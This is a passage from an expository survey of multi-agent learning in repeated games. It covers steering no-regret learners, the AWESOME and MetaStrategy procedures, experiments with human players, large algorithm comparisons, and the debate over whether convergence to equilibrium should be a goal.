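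A prediction of his behaviour could shorten the search. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that in many games an accurate simulator of the learner can reduce the number of rounds from exponential to polynomial. But if she has only a prediction of his payoffs, which may be wrong, she can't in general guarantee both nearly the Stackelberg value when the prediction is accurate and low regret when it isn't. The Stackelberg strategy may itself have high regret, as in the teaching game, where its regret is a third of a point per round.

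### When the best plan is hard to find

Even a player who knows everything about the learner has to work out how best to steer him. Finding a Stackelberg strategy is easy. For each of his possible replies, she can use linear programming to find the best mixed strategy that induces it, and then choose the best of these. Planning a sequence of moves is much harder. Deng and colleagues describe it as steering a point whose coordinates are the learner's total payoffs for each action. Each of her moves pushes the point in some direction, and its position determines how he replies. They left open how to compute the best route.

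In 2025, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman proved that no fast method can always find a nearly optimal sequence of pure actions against exponential weights, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. In October 2026, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended this to mean-based learners that meet a mild condition on how closely they track their totals. Their result holds even if the player can mix her actions in every round. In some games, any fast method falls short of the best plan by at least a fixed amount per round.

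The proof builds a game from a network in which some points are linked. The player has to activate points and later harvest them for payoff, and the learner has extra actions that reduce the player's payoff if she has activated points that are linked to each other. A nearly optimal plan would therefore reveal a large set of points with no links between them, and finding such sets is a famously hard problem.

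This result covers the worst case in games whose number of actions grows with the length of the match. We can still work out the three-action example by hand. She can also always fall back on the Stackelberg strategy, so the result only rules out a general method for getting nearly all of the extra payoff.

### People against learning programs

People try to steer opponents who are learning, even without being told that they are facing one. *Rage Against the Machines*, by Duersch, Kolb and colleagues, reports a large internet experiment in which people played against computers. Unknown to the players, each computer followed one of five learning rules: best-responding, fictitious play, imitation, reinforcement learning, or trial and error. According to the abstract published with the paper's dataset, players often tried to teach their opponents, and they could exploit every rule except imitation.

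Imitators are probably hard to teach because they don't best-respond. A player can often get a best-responder to back down by being consistently aggressive. But an imitator who sees aggression succeed becomes aggressive too, and both players do badly.

*Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, by Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, examines how far people take their influence on an opponent into account. Participants repeatedly played a competitive game with two actions each, against another person or a computer. The game's equilibrium gives both players the same average payoff. In equilibrium, one player chooses the action with their highest possible payoff more often than the other action, while their opponent chooses it less often and so has to resist the temptation of the higher payoff.

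In matches between people, only 15% of the tempted players scored more than their opponents. They chose the tempting action too often, and their opponents took advantage. Most participants' choices best fitted a model in which a player considers how her own moves will change her opponent's. About a third fitted simpler models, and fewer than 10% fitted reinforcement learning, in which a player only repeats actions that have scored well. The tempted players who thought further ahead lost by smaller margins, but they didn't score significantly more points.

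The computer opponent used fictitious play in one block of rounds and the more sophisticated influence model in another. Against it, the participants' levels of sophistication were distributed much as before, and the tempted players again scored less. So most people in this experiment seem to have understood that their opponents were reacting to them, but whether they could profit from this depended heavily on which side of the game they were playing.

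## Choosing a procedure when the kind of opponent is unknown

Predicting an opponent's moves from how often he has made them works if he is stationary, and teaching works if he is learning. A player who doesn't know which kind of opponent she faces could start cautiously and change her approach as she sees more of his play. Researchers have specified procedures of this kind by listing what a procedure must achieve against each kind of opponent. No procedure can guarantee a best response to every opponent, since for every forecasting rule there is an opponent whose play it predicts badly.

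### Settling on a best response

According to Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso were the first AI researchers to state formal requirements, in 2002. They had two:

- If the other players settle on stationary strategies, the player must settle on a stationary best response to them in the stage game.
- The player must settle on a stationary strategy.

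If two players use a procedure that meets both requirements, each settles on a best response to the other's settled strategy, so they reach a Nash equilibrium.

The second requirement can't hold against every opponent. Suppose an opponent alternates between throwing only rock and only scissors, with each stretch much longer than the last. A procedure that eventually finds the best response to any opponent who settles on a strategy will keep switching between paper and rock, so it will never settle. Bowling and Veloso therefore concentrated on self-play, in which the opponent uses the same procedure.

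Powers and Shoham also object that these requirements concern how a player acts, not what she earns. In their game of Chicken, two players each dare or yield. Both get 0 if both dare and 2 if both yield. If only one dares, she gets 4 and the other gets 1. Two players who take turns daring average 2.5 each. If both use the same stationary strategy, the most they can average is about 2.08 each, by daring a sixth of the time. A requirement to settle on a stationary strategy therefore rules out taking turns. It also sets no deadline, so a procedure could play badly for a billion rounds and still meet it.

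### Requirements on payoffs

Powers and Shoham propose three requirements that concern only average payoffs. Each allows a small shortfall, ε, and a small probability of failure, δ.

- *Targeted optimality.* Against any opponent in a class chosen beforehand, the player must average at least the payoff of a best response to him, minus ε.
- *Compatibility.* Against a copy of herself, she must average at least V − ε. To find V, remove every Nash equilibrium of the stage game that another equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other. V is her lowest payoff in those that remain.
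- *Safety.* Against anyone, she must average at least her security level, minus ε.

She must meet these targets after a number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the game.

The compatibility requirement is weaker than it looks. The table leaves out ε.

| Game | Security level | Required against a copy | What two copies could average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Prisoners' dilemma | 1 | 1 | 2 |
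| Chicken | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

Powers and Shoham's requirement for a procedure playing against a copy of itself rules out settling for hares in the stag hunt. In the other two games it adds nothing to the safety requirement, so two copies may defect forever, even though Powers and Shoham criticise Bowling and Veloso's requirements for missing the gains from cooperation.

The choice of opponent class matters even more. Powers and Shoham choose stationary opponents, whose play doesn't depend on what happened in earlier rounds, so a player can experiment on them without permanent harm. But tit-for-tat is outside this class, so earning only 1 a round against it in the prisoners' dilemma doesn't disqualify a procedure.

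### How AWESOME works

*AWESOME* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2007) describes a procedure that meets Bowling and Veloso's requirements, with convergence required only in self-play. The name stands for "Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium". The procedure works for any finite number of players and actions. The player needs to see only the others' moves, not the probabilities with which they choose them, but she must know everyone's payoffs and be able to compute an equilibrium. All copies of the procedure must compute the same equilibrium.

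1. She plays her part of the equilibrium for a block of rounds, called an epoch.
2. She compares how often each player chose each action with the equilibrium probabilities. If no difference exceeds a threshold, she plays a longer epoch and applies a smaller threshold.
3. Otherwise she picks an action at random and repeats it for the whole of the next epoch.
4. If another action would have done clearly better against the others' frequencies in that epoch, she switches to it.
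5. After each further epoch, she compares every player's frequencies with those of the epoch before. If any has changed by more than a threshold, she forgets everything and goes back to step 1. Otherwise she repeats step 4.

She includes her own moves in these tests because a copy of her would be testing them too, so both abandon the equilibrium at the same moment. As a side effect, switching actions in step 4 usually makes her fail her own test in step 5, and she starts again. In the long run she settles against a stationary opponent only when her random pick in step 3 happens to be a best response. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this eventually happens with probability 1, and that copies of her reach a Nash equilibrium with probability 1. Hart and Mas-Colell's result about uncoupled rules doesn't apply to AWESOME, which uses the other players' payoffs.

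### Testing whether he has changed

The test in step 5 can give both false positives and false negatives. Suppose the game is matching pennies, the epochs last ten rounds and the threshold is 0.25. The player then decides that her opponent has changed if his number of heads differs by three or more between epochs.

| What he really does | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 | Change in share of heads | Her verdict |
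|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin throughout | HTHTTHTTHT | HHTHTHHTHH | 0.3 | Changed |
| Tosses a coin, then shows heads 80% of the time | HTHHTTHHTH | HHHTHHHTHH | 0.2 | Stationary |
| Alternates | HTHTHTHTHT | HTHTHTHTHT | 0 | Stationary |

All three verdicts are wrong. The test raises a false alarm about 26% of the time against the man who always tosses a coin, and misses the second man's change about 39% of the time. With epochs of 200 rounds and a threshold of 0.2, these error rates fall to about 0.01% and 1%.

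Fixed settings still fail in the long run, because even a small constant chance of a false alarm would keep her restarting forever. She would also usually miss changes smaller than 0.2. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore shrink the thresholds towards zero and lengthen the epochs fast enough that she has a positive chance of never raising a false alarm.

Longer epochs don't help against the opponent who alternates. His frequencies always match the equilibrium, so AWESOME tosses a coin against him forever and averages 0.

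This caution also makes the procedure slow. On the schedule that Conitzer and Sandholm used in their trials, the epochs in rock-paper-scissors last about 48, 340, 1,300, 3,500 and 7,900 rounds, and the threshold for rejecting the equilibrium falls from 1/2 to 1/6. The rock-lover's frequency of rock is 1/6 above the equilibrium frequency, so a player using AWESOME won't detect him for at least 13,000 rounds. She could detect him within about 200 by counting his throws. If she happens to pick scissors once AWESOME does detect him, she may lose for much longer. Step 4 requires such a large improvement in the early epochs that she would keep throwing scissors for about 17 million rounds. AWESOME guarantees only that she will eventually play a best response.

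Conitzer and Sandholm's trials lasted 2,500 rounds. Against an opponent who played rock 40% of the time and paper 60%, AWESOME found the best response, but more slowly than fictitious play. In Shapley's game, two copies of AWESOME stayed at the equilibrium, while two copies of fictitious play cycled. This test was easy for AWESOME because its copies started at the equilibrium and every threshold they faced during the trial was at least a quarter.

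AWESOME also does not guarantee a minimum payoff. An opponent who knows the procedure can throw only rock until the player abandons the equilibrium, see which action the player is repeating, and beat it in every round of the next epoch.

### Bully, respond or retreat

Powers and Shoham's own procedure, MetaStrategy, does have a floor on its payoff. It combines three strategies from earlier sections: committing to the mix that earns the most if the opponent best-responds (which they call "bullying"), best-responding to the frequencies of his past actions, and playing the security strategy. The numbers below are the MetaStrategy settings used by Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2014) in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*.

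The player bullies for 10,000 rounds and then for up to 80,000 more. During the second stage, in each round when bullying is earning less than it should, she has a 1 in 20,000 chance of giving up and best-responding instead. She then compares the opponent's move frequencies in the first 10,000 rounds with those in the latest 10,000. If they nearly match, she treats him as stationary and best-responds to his whole record. If they don't match and bullying is working, she keeps bullying. Otherwise she best-responds to his last 1,000 moves. From then on, whenever her recent average falls below her security level, she plays her security strategy for 1,000 rounds.

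The procedure gives up at random so that two copies of it don't stay deadlocked. In Chicken, two bullies both dare and get nothing. With these settings, one of them gives up after about 10,000 rounds on average and then yields, earning 1 a round while the other earns 4. This satisfies the compatibility requirement.

Powers and Shoham prove that the procedure meets all three requirements for stationary opponents. The number of rounds it needs is proportional to 1/(ε³δ), so halving the shortfall ε takes eight times as many rounds. The fallback limits further losses only after she has already lost something, whereas Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule for safe exploitation never risks more than the opponent has already given away through mistakes.

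The test for stationary opponents also fails to distinguish an opponent who learned quickly, and whose play then stopped changing, from one who never learns. Suppose the player is bullying a fictitious player in the teaching game by playing Up 40% of the time. He starts playing Right almost immediately and keeps playing it, so she earns 3.6 a round and his early and late frequencies match. She concludes that he is stationary and switches to Down, the best response to Right. She then earns 4 a round for about 18,000 rounds, until his count of her past play favours Left, and 2 a round from then on. The fallback doesn't help, because 2 is her security level.

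### Comparisons across many games

Powers and Shoham tested MetaStrategy in a tournament with ten other procedures, six that adapt and four that follow a fixed strategy. The games came from GAMUT, a program that generates games of many standard types. Each match lasted 200,000 rounds, and only the last 20,000 counted. MetaStrategy earned the most against every opponent except itself. Bullying earned more against MetaStrategy, because MetaStrategy always gives way to a bully. When each procedure played a copy of itself, MetaStrategy came a close second. These results are good evidence that MetaStrategy ends up playing well, but they leave out whatever it lost earlier while identifying its opponent.

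Zawadzki and colleagues ran a larger comparison of 11 procedures, including AWESOME and MetaStrategy. They generated 600 two-player games with 2 to 10 actions per player and played every pairing of procedures in every game, a total of 72,600 matches. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, of which they recorded the last 10,000. Other researchers' published tests of new procedures had often covered only one or two games.

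Their most surprising finding was that Q-learning did better than many newer, more complicated procedures. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, usually plays the one with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another at random. The version they used made about 400 random choices in a match. Q-learning doesn't model the opponent or even take into account that there is one. With enough experimenting and a suitable learning rate, it finds a best response to a stationary opponent. But Shoham and colleagues point out that ignoring the opponent can fail if the opponent adapts to past play.

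The result depends partly on the procedures' settings, which Zawadzki and colleagues mostly took from earlier publications without tuning, and they note that some procedures are very sensitive to them. It still suggests that a procedure with stronger guarantees won't necessarily earn more against a mixed field. These results also provide little evidence about short matches. MetaStrategy spends its first 90,000 rounds deciding what to do, so it would be useless in a 1,000-hand poker match. Johanson and colleagues' program, which chose among four prepared counter-strategies according to how well each was doing, is better suited to matches of that length.

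### The dispute over equilibrium

In 2007 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the article by Shoham and colleagues together with several replies. They argued that research on learning in games had mixed up five aims:

- computing equilibria and other properties of games
- describing how people and other natural agents learn
- finding which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other
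- controlling a team of programs that share a goal
- earning a high payoff against independent opponents

They wrote that, for the last of these, convergence to an equilibrium "is not a goal in and of itself". They thought it poorly motivated to invent a learning rule and then ask whether it converges.

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) had already objected that earlier work did not require learning rules to be rational. They proposed rules that form an equilibrium with each other, so a player who switches to a different rule soon stops gaining from the switch. Shoham and colleagues knew of no other work on the third aim.

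Conitzer and Sandholm defend convergence as a minimum requirement for a learning procedure. If players care only about the current round, the only equilibria of the repeated game are those of the stage game, so a procedure meant to work however much players value the future must be able to reach them. The same is true if the rounds are only practice for a real match. They also think convergence of average play isn't enough, because a player who never randomises hasn't learned to play the game even if her frequencies look right, as with the two players using fictitious play who earned 0 in every round. They concede that a player might do better by steering the learning process towards an equilibrium that favours her.

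Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, thought that Shoham and colleagues had framed the subject too narrowly. His example was simulated robot soccer, in which each of 22 players makes a decision ten times a second with incomplete information. Soccer is formally a game, but there is little hope of finding an equilibrium at that scale, and the practical problem is deciding which parts of the task a program should learn. He also defended single-learner methods as a reasonable first attempt when there are other players, and Q-learning's results in the large comparison support him.

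Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, give equilibrium a larger role. They study populations in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. If such a population returns to a resting point after any small disturbance, that point is a Nash equilibrium. In one of their examples, half the traders in an auction initially use a strategy that imitates human bidding and half use an automated one. The model predicts that all the traders will end up using the automated strategy if the auction matches buyers and sellers only at set times, and the human-like strategy if trades can happen at any moment.

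Tuyls and Parsons nevertheless agree that individual payoffs matter more than equilibrium analysis when agents act out of self-interest. A trader in their auction could use the equilibrium to predict what the others will eventually do, but she would still have to work out her own best response. In the meantime, the others may play quite differently.
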